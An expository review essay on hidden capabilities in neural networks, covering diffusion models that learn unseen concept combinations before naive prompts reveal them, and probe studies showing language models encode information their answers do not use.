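If two concepts have $\mu_1 = 1$, $\mu_2 = 2$ and a spread of 0.05, then $a_1 \approx 0.5$ and $a_2 \approx 2$, so the network learns the stronger concept four times as fast. At $t = 0.8$ it has reached 80% of the correct value for the stronger concept but only 33% for the weaker one. Its output is about (0.33, 1.6), which is closer to the training cluster at (0, 2) than to the correct answer, (1, 2).

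The diffusion model made the same kind of mistake. Its early images of small blue circles looked like small red ones when the size signal was stronger, and like large blue ones when the colour signal was stronger. Park and colleagues call this *concept memorization*: given an unfamiliar request, the model produces something close to the training class that shares the request's most conspicuous concept. When the signals were very unequal, the model's outputs moved almost all the way to the wrong class before turning towards the right one.

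Networks with more layers can learn less directly. Yang and colleagues showed that a two-layer network may start towards the correct answer, swing back towards a training cluster and then return. Early in training, a link can form from the input for the strong concept to the output for the weak one. This link raises the weak output by accident, so the network seems to be learning the combination. Training then removes the link, and the output gets worse until the link from the weak concept's own input has grown. Yang and colleagues repeated the small-blue-circle experiment with a diffusion model and found a similar pattern, in which error on the unseen class fell, rose and fell again.

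### What happened after 6,000 steps

In the original experiment, the path for small blue circles turned abruptly while the model was still drawing the wrong picture. Park and colleagues suspected that by then the model could already vary colour and size separately. They tested copies of the model from different points in training, in five runs with different random seeds:

| Method | What the researchers changed | When small blue circles appeared |
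|---|---|---|
| Naive prompting | Nothing | From about 8,000 steps in some runs, never in others |
| Overprompting | The colour input, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) | From about 6,000 steps in all five runs |
| Linear latent intervention | The activations that encode the request | From about 6,000 steps in all five runs |

The latent intervention works on the embedding $h$, a list of activations that a small module computes from the colour and size inputs. The researchers replaced it with

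$$h' = h + \alpha\, h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\, h_{\text{large}}.$$

To get $h_{\text{blue}}$, they embedded a very strong blue, (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and took the part of $h$ in the same direction as that embedding. They got $h_{\text{large}}$ in the same way from a large size. The edit therefore strengthens "blue" and weakens "large" in the embedding of a request for a small blue circle.

They tried 16 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, using four values of each. For overprompting, they tried five colour inputs, from the ordinary blue to the very strong one, and reported the best result. So the table compares a single ordinary prompt with the best of several attempts.

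The delay might lie in either the embedding module, which turns the input numbers into $h$, or the main network, which uses $h$ to remove noise from the picture. Park and colleagues put the embedding module from the end of training into earlier copies of the model. If the main network at 6,000 steps can already draw small blue circles and lacks only a suitable embedding, the ordinary prompt should work with this module.

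The swap worked in some runs, at about the time when the other two methods began to work, and failed in others. For the runs where it worked, the test shows that the delay was in the link from the input to the internal concepts. The main text limits the claim to runs in which the finished model responds to naive prompting. That limit is reasonable, because a module that never learned to encode the request properly cannot help an earlier copy of the model. An appendix makes the weaker claim that the two parts may learn separately in some runs.

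### Competence and performance

Park and colleagues describe the result with a distinction from cognitive science, which they trace to Noam Chomsky's work on language. *Competence* is having a capability, and *performance* is using it in a particular situation. A bilingual person who speaks only English at work is still competent in Portuguese, so an observer at the office would underestimate their abilities. The paper's example from machine learning is BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Models at first did badly on several of its tasks, but did much better once researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning.

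The distinction fits the circles less well. The bilingual person can switch to Portuguese as soon as a visitor needs it, and the language models needed only a different prompt, but at 7,000 steps the diffusion model fails on the kind of input it was trained to follow. Whether it counts as competent depends on how much help the test allows. With no limit on the help, every image model would count as competent to produce any picture, since a researcher could write the activations for that picture into its last layer.

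### Women with hats and yellow strawberries

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They trained a model on men with hats, men without hats and women without hats, then asked it for women with hats. Naive prompting still gave mostly women without hats after 2 million training steps, but editing the embedding began to produce women with hats at around 500,000 steps.

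The hats are the paper's most striking case because the gap between the methods never closed. This also makes the gap harder to describe as a delay. One can say that the link from input to concepts was still forming for the circles, but nobody knows whether it would ever have formed for the hats.

A second test, on faces, used smiling women as the unseen class. The main text reports that the model learned to generate them, but the appendix reports that it had not fully done so after 2 million training steps. The model often moved closer to the target on one concept while moving away on the other. It first generated non-smiling women before its path turned, so the test reproduced the shape of the path better than its endpoint.

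In a different experiment, Park and colleagues asked PixArt-α, an image generator from 2023, for a yellow strawberry, and it drew a red one. Strawberries are nearly always red, so captions rarely mention their color, and a model may learn to associate the word "strawberry" alone with red.

To imitate this, they trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the colour in some of the prompts for red triangles. They then asked for a blue triangle, with nothing hidden. Models that had always received the colour drew a blue triangle. As the share of hidden colours rose, the triangles turned purple and then red. Park and colleagues describe this with a simple rule in which the colour that the model aims for is

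$$1 - 0.01\,\alpha,$$

where 1 is blue, 0 is red and $\alpha$ is the percentage of prompts with a hidden colour. At 50% the rule gives 0.5, which is purple. They chose the rule to match the observed drift, so it summarises the result without explaining it.

Overprompting also helped here. With half the colours hidden, prompting with an exaggerated blue produced correct triangles after about 1,000 steps, while naive prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. So even when the captions have tied "triangle" to "red", the model can retain some ability to separate them. The paper does not report the same test with every colour hidden, where nothing in the training data would indicate that a triangle's colour can be set.

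### Whether a strong intervention creates the ability

An exaggerated input may make up for something the model has not learned, as well as reveal what it has. Park and colleagues reply that none of their methods worked before the turn at about 6,000 steps, and that different methods then began to work at about the same time. If exaggeration alone were enough, the same edits should have worked at 3,000 steps. The search over 16 combinations doesn't explain the result either, because the same search failed earlier in training.

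This reply rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which the intervention does all the work. A subtler version is harder to exclude. Measure colour as the blue value minus the red value, so that ordinary red is −0.2, ordinary blue is 0.2 and the strongest exaggerated blue is 0.9. Suppose that for small circles the model moves only a fraction $g$ of the way from ordinary red to the colour in the request. It then draws

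$$-0.2 + 0.4g \quad \text{for ordinary blue}, \qquad -0.2 + 1.1g \quad \text{for exaggerated blue}.$$

The ordinary request gives a bluish circle only if $g$ is above 0.5, but the exaggerated one does so as soon as $g$ passes 0.18. If $g$ rose slowly throughout training, overprompting would work earlier than naive prompting without any sudden change in the model, because the exaggeration would compensate for a partly learned skill.

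On this account, a stronger exaggeration should work earlier than a milder one. The published curves include only the best of the five inputs, so they can't show whether it did. Overprompting and the latent intervention both push the embedding further towards blue, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The embedding swap is a more independent test because it doesn't exaggerate anything, but it succeeded in only some runs.

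The sudden turn is better evidence that something changed quickly. It looked just as sharp with *classifier-free guidance*, a technique many image generators use to amplify the difference between the model's predictions with and without the request. Guidance improved results on the unseen class only after the turn.

Not every sudden improvement means sudden learning, though. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, an earlier study by the same group, scored a picture by multiplying the scores for its shape, colour and size. If a model has a chance $p$ of learning each concept at every step, the chance that it has learned all $n$ of them after $t$ steps is

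$$\left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the chance for a single concept rises from 65% to 88% between steps 10 and 20, while the chance for all three rises from 28% to 68%, so the combined skill appears more abruptly than any of its parts. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting colour and size on separate axes, where the turn is visible.

The most defensible conclusion is that from about 6,000 steps the model contains most of what it needs to draw small blue circles, and that the right input can bring it out. The model *uses* its representation of "blue", in the sense used in the Othello experiments, because strengthening it makes small circles blue. It is less certain whether the skill was already complete and only hidden.

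### Combining concepts that come with the picture

Even a complete hidden skill would be limited evidence that the model had inverted the process behind its data. Inversion means recovering the settings $z$ from a picture $x$, but Park and colleagues gave the model $z$ and asked for $x$. The model learned something like $G$, and the test shows that what it learned also works for a combination of settings that was not in training.

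That is an achievement, because a network that only stored three classes would fail. But the experiments don't test whether the model would have found colour and size by itself, since it received them as separate numbers from the start. It did not receive the circle's position or the background colour, and the experiments don't examine how it represents either.

Yang and colleagues trained networks on a simplified problem in which the only task was to return the concept values they received. The networks still learned strong concepts first, copied training clusters early on and eventually generalised to the unseen combination. These patterns of learning can therefore occur even when there are no concepts to discover.

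Farid and colleagues came closer to testing discovery by giving the model less information. They trained diffusion models on simple shapes with three concepts and compared several kinds of input:

| Input during training | Result for unseen combinations |
|---|---|
| Exact values of all concepts | The model learned all of them |
| Two categories per concept, such as "red" or "blue", instead of exact values | Less stable, with some failures |
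| Exact values, but each with a 10% chance of being absent | Several combinations failed |
| Categories, each with a 10% chance of being absent | The most failures |

The models received every value at test time. Farid and colleagues attribute the failures to values missing during training, which the model has to infer from the picture without a label. The models performed worst where the task started to resemble inversion. Text prompts gave similar results, and captions for ordinary photographs leave out far more than one concept in ten.

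Labels are not always enough, either. In one of Okawa and colleagues' experiments, the model had all the labels, but the only small objects in its training data were blue triangles. When asked for small circles, it drew small triangles. Further training with large blue triangles added did not correct the error, and adding small circles overwrote what the model had learned about other classes.

### Larger grids and more objects

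Since 2023, other experiments have tested how far models can combine concepts when there are more values, more objects or more realistic pictures. Okawa and colleagues began by training a model on four of the toy world's eight kinds of object: large red circles and the three kinds that differ from them in one concept. The model learned combinations with two changes first, such as small blue circles. It learned small blue triangles, which change all three concepts, last, after about 40 passes through the data. A test on faces mostly followed the same order, with one exception that Okawa and colleagues attribute to the larger number of women in the photographs.

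The number of different combinations in the training data matters more than the number of pictures. Sethi and colleagues trained models on about 15,000 pictures of coloured shapes and varied the number of colours in which each shape appeared. With two colours per shape, the models got about 40% of the unseen pairings right. With four, they got between 59% and 100%, and with six or more they got all of them. Adding more pictures of familiar pairings did not consistently improve the results. A plausible explanation is that a model needs examples of a shape in several colours before training favours treating shape and colour as separate.

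The circles may be an easier case than that standard suggests. Although blue occurs with only one size, Park and colleagues drew the exact colours and sizes from a range of values around each class. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* that continuous inputs like these cover the possible combinations unusually densely, and that the earlier successes involved only single objects.

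Their own test used scenes with several objects and ten categories for each concept. The models had to combine the colours of a sphere and a cube, a colour with a number of objects, or a colour with the direction from one object to another. The researchers withheld up to 80 of the 100 possible pairings.

The more pairings were withheld from training, the worse the models did on them, and larger data sets only partly made up for it. Performance declined least on pairs of colours and most on directions. When half the pairings were left out of training, the models tended to confuse similar colours or to draw one object too many or too few, but their errors in direction had no clear pattern. In a more realistic version with everyday objects, models asked for two objects that had never appeared together often produced only one.

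Pretrained models have similar weaknesses. Jeong and colleagues report that text-to-image models score above 80% on a standard test when the prompt describes one object, but often below 50% when it describes several. When they further trained the 2024 model Stable Diffusion 3 on pictures with known numbers of objects, its training error fell steadily but its counting got worse. Sethi and colleagues tested eight pretrained models. None followed a requested size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58% of the time.

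How well a model combines concepts also depends on its design. Farid and colleagues found that a diffusion model handled unseen combinations of facial features much better than a model that predicts discrete image tokens. They changed one component at a time and traced most of the difference to the type of output. Models that predict continuous values combined concepts well, even without the diffusion objective, while models that choose from a fixed list of tokens did not.

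### How a model might combine concepts

In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) found that models trained on the same pictures can succeed or fail at drawing more objects than those pictures contained, depending on the form of the input. The training pictures were computer-drawn scenes with one to three objects. One model received the locations as a grid, with the number of objects in each cell, and could draw up to seven objects in the right places. Another received the same locations as a list of coordinates and could draw no more than three. A third received the location of only one object per picture and could draw two.

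What the successful model drew at each point depended mostly on nearby pixels and nearby entries in the grid, so a request for a seventh object affected only one part of the picture. Bradley proved that if each condition controls its own region of the picture and the regions are independent, the ideal denoiser is also local, predicting each pixel only from its region and the condition that governs it.

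To test whether locality caused the models' success or was only correlated with it, Bradley rebuilt the failing models so that they had to work locally. After training on the same pictures, the rebuilt models could draw up to nine objects. This is stronger evidence about mechanism than the overprompting results because it identifies a specific property of the computation and shows that adding it produces the skill.

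It also suggests a modest version of inversion, in which the local model only has to separate the parts of the picture that the process separates. It doesn't have to represent the whole scene or the number of objects. But "watercolour" and "cat" don't occupy separate regions, so locality in the pixels can't explain how a model paints a cat in watercolour. Bradley found that in SDXL, a large text-to-image model from 2023, different words mostly did not have separate effects on the pixels, though there was some evidence that they had separate effects on the network's internal features.

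### Hidden capabilities beyond toy data

If large models have hidden capabilities like those in the circle experiment, methods that leave the weights unchanged should be able to reveal them. In a small demonstration, Park and colleagues helped Stable Diffusion 1.4 combine concepts by exaggerating part of a prompt. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) provides more systematic evidence, using a method that searches a pretrained model's predictions for prototypes of the required concepts and combines them to guide the generation of a new picture. The results support the idea that pretrained models already encode some unseen combinations, but the method applies only when the model knows each separate concept from training.

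Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, reach a much less hopeful conclusion. They study a standard way of combining requests. To get a room with a couch and a painting, one takes the model's denoising direction for "couch", adds the direction for "painting" and subtracts the direction for an empty room. In terms of probabilities, the target is

$$P(x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{couch}}(x)\,P_{\text{painting}}(x)}{P_{\text{empty}}(x)}.$$

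However, rooms with both objects are rare in all three training distributions, so the model has had little training in denoising them, and its predictions are least accurate where the method needs them. Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in some such settings, no technique that leaves an ordinary diffusion model unchanged can efficiently produce the right pictures.

The first test used points in a plane. One training distribution was wide, another was tall, and the target was both. With exact denoising directions, the results were close to the target, at a distance of 0.11 on the paper's measure. With directions from a model trained on 10,000 samples, the distance was 0.39. A correction method that generates many candidates at once and keeps the most promising ones amplified the model's mistakes, and with 256 candidates the distance rose to 2.82.

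In pictures of rooms, the model sometimes combined a couch with a painting, though often only one of them appeared. It never combined a couch with a coffee table when that pairing was rare in training, and its attempts were badly distorted. A couch and a painting usually occupy different parts of the picture, as Bradley's account requires, while a couch and a coffee table share the same area of floor.

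Small blue circles are the same kind of case as these rooms, because no training class included them. Once the model had passed its turning point, changing the request was enough to produce them, so the obstacle that Soiffer and colleagues describe can't be universal. But the circle model had only two concepts to combine and received an exact number for each, which makes it an unusually favourable case for finding hidden capabilities.

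## Information that language models encode but do not act on

Researchers have reported language models whose activations contain information that their answers don't reflect. This gap resembles the one in the circle experiment, where the model could nearly draw small blue circles before it drew one in response to an ordinary request. The size of the gap is hard to judge because studies often score activations and answers on different scales, and probes usually receive training that the model does not.

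### A grid made of words

A language model can pick up the layout of an invented world from its prompt alone. In 2025 Park and another group of colleagues placed 16 common, unrelated words, such as "city" and "wing", at random in a four-by-four grid, one to each cell. They made lists by starting at one word, moving to a neighbouring cell, writing down the word there, and repeating this several hundred times. They then gave the lists to language models without describing the grid. As a list grew longer, the model's activations for the words took on the shape of the grid.

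In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a layout. They studied four open models: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The layouts were grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk.

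They used two measures of how well the activations fit the layout. Both start by averaging each word's activations at one layer over a stretch of 50 steps, which gives word $i$ a vector $h_i$. The normalised *Dirichlet energy* is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{\sum_{i,j} \|h_i - h_j\|^2},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the two words are neighbours and 0 if they are not. It is low when neighbours have similar activations. The *distance correlation* compares all pairs of words, and is high when words that are many steps apart in the layout also have very different activations.

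Suppose that three words lie on a line in the order city, wing, lamp, and that each has a single activation:

| Activations of city, wing and lamp | Squared distances: city–wing, wing–lamp, city–lamp | Dirichlet energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 4, 1, 1 | 5/6 = 0.83 | −0.5 |

The activations in the top row reproduce the line. In the bottom row, "lamp" has moved between the other two words, and both measures get worse.

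Longer lists generally gave a better fit, as Park's group had found. There were exceptions, including OLMo 2 on the 16-word line, where the fit appeared quickly and collapsed later in the list.

### A delay of a few tokens

Lepori and colleagues then asked the models to continue the list, using two formats. In one, the list began the model's own reply, so the model only had to add the next word. In the other, the list was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated the list's last word from the model's answer. Any neighbour of the last word counted as correct.

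The models reliably chose a neighbour when they continued their own reply, but struggled when the formatting tokens intervened. The activations fitted the layout about equally well in both formats, and if anything slightly better in the one where the models failed, so a worse representation doesn't explain the difference. Lengthening the list to 1,500 steps did not help.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. But they infer this from the models' wrong answers and did not edit the activations, as researchers did with the Othello board. It is also unclear whether the models used the grid when they succeeded. If "wing" followed "city" earlier in the list, a model that has just read "city" can copy "wing" without using the grid. Formatting tokens make this copying harder because the last token the model reads is no longer a word from the list. So the grid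 may have been inert in both formats, and the formatting tokens may only have disrupted the copying.

### Two steps down

A further task was harder to solve by copying. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two cells below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Words two cells apart never follow each other directly in the walk, so the model had to combine information from different parts of it.

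All four models did poorly. The best scores were about 40%, on the 16-word grid, for the rules "one step down" and "two steps down". Even there, the models may have made little use of the grid. For one step down, picking a random neighbour from the walk gives the right answer 33% of the time. For two steps down, guessing by elimination works about as well. The prompt had six examples of this rule, and if they were all different, the examples and the question used 13 of the 16 words, leaving three possible answers.

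The models might have failed because they couldn't work out the rule. To check this, the researchers gave them the coordinates of every word in plain text, followed by the same kind of examples. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75% on the 16-word grid. Those models could usually infer and apply the rule when the layout was given as text.

Part of the problem may be that the model's representation of the grid weakened after the walk. Lepori and colleagues compared the activations for the same words in the walk and in the examples of the rule, and found that they matched the grid less well in the examples. "Encoded but not used" is therefore slightly misleading, because the model encoded the grid while reading the walk but only partly carried it over to where it was needed. Longer walks did not solve this, and neither did putting three completed versions of the task before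 the real question.

### Reasoning models on the same task

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they could in principle reconstruct the grid in those steps. The walk shows which words are neighbours, and this determines the grid up to rotations and reflections. The examples show which direction counts as down.

Lepori and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 with walks of 1,500 steps. Some did much better than the open models on lines, for both the one-step and the two-step rule, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Yet when the two Gemini models received the coordinates in words, they solved the task almost perfectly.

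The researchers also asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. Both models usually mentioned a grid of the right size. The grading required only this, so an answer passed even if it put words in the wrong cells. When told the size of the grid and that the examples linked positions to positions, the models gave better answers but still made errors.

The contribution of the written reasoning is unclear. Restricting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often made it worse, while turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made it much better. The models' activations are not public, so nobody outside the companies can check whether they encoded the grid. The models may have failed because they did not encode its layout. All four models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the stronger models of late 2026.

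### Facts that a model ranks correctly but never writes

In the grid experiments, the information came from the prompt. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied facts that models had learned in training, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They needed a common scale to compare the knowledge in a model's activations with the knowledge in its outputs.

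Their solution is to score both by ranking. For a question $q$, take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. A scoring method $S$ gives each answer a number, and the model's knowledge of the fact according to that method is the share of pairs in the right order:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

*External* knowledge is measured by scores based on the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or the probability of the word "True" when the model is shown the answer and asked whether it is correct. *Internal* knowledge is measured by a linear probe on the model's activations as it reads the question and the answer.

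Gekhman and colleagues illustrate this with the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. For the model Gemma 2 9B, the scores were:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
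| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The study covered about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers collected 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. Internal knowledge was greater than external knowledge for every model and every type of fact. The relative gap averaged 40% (for example, a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a 40% gap). The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3.

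Each of these gaps is measured against the best external score, which was always the probability of "True". The probe and the "True" question are both given the answer, so the gaps can't be explained by recognising an answer being easier than recalling it.

It probably does explain a more surprising result. For 7% to 9% of the questions, depending on the criteria, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to a word on the tip of one's tongue. The result is more convincing because of how they trained the probe. Their examples of correct answers were the model's own first choices, and their examples of wrong answers came from more random sampling, so a probe that had merely learned to detect likely answers would have ranked the unwritten ones low.

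The practical benefit was small. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

A probe that ranks answers well doesn't show whether the model uses the same information when it writes. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tried to test this with reasoning problems. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct, and found that the probe also worked to some extent on other models. When they removed the directions that carried this information, only 1.5% of the answers changed in one test and 5.5% in another. But the probe was right only 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so removing such a weak signal was unlikely to have a large effect.

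### Missed medical hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, could detect hazards that required action in 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians had identified 144 hazards. The model's answers detected 65 of them (45.1%), but a linear probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%. The paper subtracts the first percentage from the second and reports a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action.

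The subtraction isn't meaningful, because the two percentages measure different things. The probe's score is an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing gives 50%. The 45.1% figure is the share of hazards the model warned about, which depends on how readily it gives warnings.

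For example, suppose two hazards score 0.4 and 0.3, two harmless cases score 0.2 and 0.1, and the alarm sounds at 0.5. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 100%, but the alarm detects 0% of the hazards. Similarly, on the Volvo question, the probe ranked every pair correctly, but a rule that accepted only answers with scores above 0.5 would have rejected all six.

Accuracy, the share of all 400 cases that a method classifies correctly, allows a fairer comparison:

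| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Call every case harmless | 64.0% |
| The model's written answers | 70.3% |
| Guess from the source of the text alone | 80.0% |
| Probe on the earliest layer | 95.5% |
| Probe on layer 23, the layer with the best AUROC | 96.3% |

The gap on this scale is 26 points. Some of the gap arises because the researchers searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice addressed to a care worker, such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. A better search raised the share of detected hazards from 45.1% to 72.9%.

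The third row of the table shows a problem with the data. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only this physician's writing style would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe did better, so it must have detected more than who wrote each message. But it was almost as accurate on the earliest layer as on layer 23, which suggests that the words in the text were nearly enough to identify the hazards. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard for a *learned* world model excludes information that a simple function can read from the input.

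Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the missed hazards by editing activations. They used Qwen and Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its computation through a layer of more than 33,000 named medical concepts:

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: change concepts related to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: change random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
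| Qwen: strengthen 20 features associated with hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a "detected" direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a "detected" direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The "detected" direction runs from the average activations for missed hazards to the average for detected ones. It gave the best results, but only at high strength, and it left three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. The counts also leave out harmless cases. A direction that made the model more cautious about everything would correct missed hazards too, but it would also cause more false alarms.

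These failures are weak evidence that the models do not use their information about hazards. In Steerling, the concepts were almost always close to zero and seem to have contributed little to the model's computation even before the edits. The features for Qwen came from a tool that the researchers trained on only these 400 cases. Strengthening random features in Qwen also had no effect, so the edits may have been too weak to change anything. Each edit to Qwen changed only one layer, whereas Li, Hopkins and colleagues had to edit several layers of the Othello network.

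### Playing worse than the available information allows

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured a gap between the information a model encodes and the information it acts on, without editing any activations. They used games in which a player has to infer something hidden. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B. The prompt gives the payoffs and the history of play, but not the opponent's probability of choosing each action. The researchers trained a linear probe to read this probability from the model's activations just before it chose.

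They then calculated the *best response* to the decoded belief, which is the action with the highest expected payoff if the belief is right. Suppose that the payoffs are:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 6 | 2 |
| Model plays B | 3 | 5 |

If the probe gives a 70% chance that the opponent will play A, then playing A has an expected payoff of $0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 2 = 4.8$ and playing B has an expected payoff of $0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 5 = 3.6$, so A is the best response. If the true chance is 75%, always playing A earns 5.0 per round on average. A model that plays A only 60% of the time earns $0.6 \times 5.0 + 0.4 \times 3.5 = 4.4$, which is 0.6 less than it would earn by always playing the best response to the decoded belief.

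In 1,000 such games with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, best responses to the decoded beliefs earned more than the models' own play about 95% of the time. Llama's play achieved 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Responding to its decoded beliefs would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

Sobotka and colleagues argue that this gap exists regardless of what the probe captures. An edit may fail because the researcher changed the wrong representation. The payoff comparison avoids that problem because it involves no edit. If a simple function of the activations leads to better choices than the model makes, the model has failed to use information available to it, even if its own computation works quite differently.

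The argument is sound, but it shows less than the phrase "belief-action gap" suggests. The prompt lists the opponent's past moves, and their frequencies are a good estimate of the opponent's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues found that a probe on this raw information predicted the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe on the activations. Someone could therefore make the same argument about the prompt instead of the model's internals.

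In half of the games, beliefs about the opponent don't matter, because the same action is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew all payoffs at random from the same range, so either action is equally likely to be better against an opponent who plays A, and the same holds independently against an opponent who plays B. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A model that picks the worse action in such a game has failed to compare payoffs, and using its beliefs better would not help.

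The 95% figure also includes small losses, because a model that chooses the better action with probability 0.9 still earns less than one that always chooses it. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only each model's most probable action, the models still earned significantly less than the best responses.

The study also found that the models favoured the letter A, which helps to locate the failure. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the decoded belief, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, not the order in which the prompt listed the actions.

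Telling the models their own decoded beliefs changed their choices considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs, whereas putting the hidden information into words helped a great deal in the grid experiments. So at least part of the difficulty in these games seems to be working out what to do with a belief. In the simple game, pushing the activations along the probe's direction moved the models' choices towards the expected ones in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The decoded belief therefore influences choices in that game, but only weakly.

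The researchers also asked the models directly what the opponent's strategy was. Best responses to these stated beliefs also earned more than the models' own play. This comparison needs no probe, so it can be applied to closed models too. For GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

### Whether the probe has an unfair advantage

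A probe is trained on labelled examples that show exactly which distinction the researcher has in mind and where to draw the line, while the model has to infer both from a prompt. The probe might therefore be more accurate than the model even if the model could use its own representations well.

In the medical study, for example, 21 of the 144 hazards concern privacy. The probe could learn from the labels that privacy counts as a hazard, but the model received only the phrase "clinical hazard requiring action". The model's answer counted as a detection only if it contained advice such as seeking emergency care or calling a doctor.

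Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, designed a fairer comparison using computer-aided design drawings. These drawings consist of lines, circles and other elements, and designers specify relations between them, such as parallel, tangent or concentric. The researchers wrote the drawings as text that included the coordinates but left out the relations. A probe and the model then chose among the same eight labels for the same 2,000 pairs of elements.

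They scored both by macro-F1. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the method's uses of that label that are correct with the share of the label's true cases that the method finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all labels, and guessing gives about 0.125. Across eight models, the probes scored between 0.68 and 0.73, and the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. So the gap remains when both are tested on the same cases and scored on the same scale.

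Some of it came from a preference for particular labels. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. The researchers corrected for this by measuring how probable each label was when the prompt contained no drawing and adjusting the answers accordingly. This *calibration* raised the models' scores to between 0.14 and 0.38, still far below the probes' scores.

Finally, they gave the probe and the model the same small amount of training, 50 labelled pairs for each relation. The model learned from them through low-rank fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a network. A classifier that saw only the numbers in the drawing learned from the same 400 pairs:

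| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers without training | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Model's answers after calibration | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Model's answers after fine-tuning on 400 pairs | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Probe trained on 400 pairs | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Best classifier trained on the numbers from 400 pairs | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Probe trained on the full data set | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

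With equal training, the models answered slightly better than the probes did. The objection is therefore largely right about the size of the gap, since a few hundred examples were enough to close it. But the activations contained useful information that the models' answers did not reflect before this training. Otherwise the probes should have done no better than the classifier that was given only the numbers.

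Fine-tuning may have produced this result by teaching the model to report relations that its activations already encoded, or by changing the representations themselves. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Their edits also did not settle whether the original models used the information. Restoring damaged activations repaired the probe's predictions, but this does not show that it repaired the model's answers. Adding a direction for "parallel" rarely produced the answer "parallel", and did so no more reliably than adding random directions.

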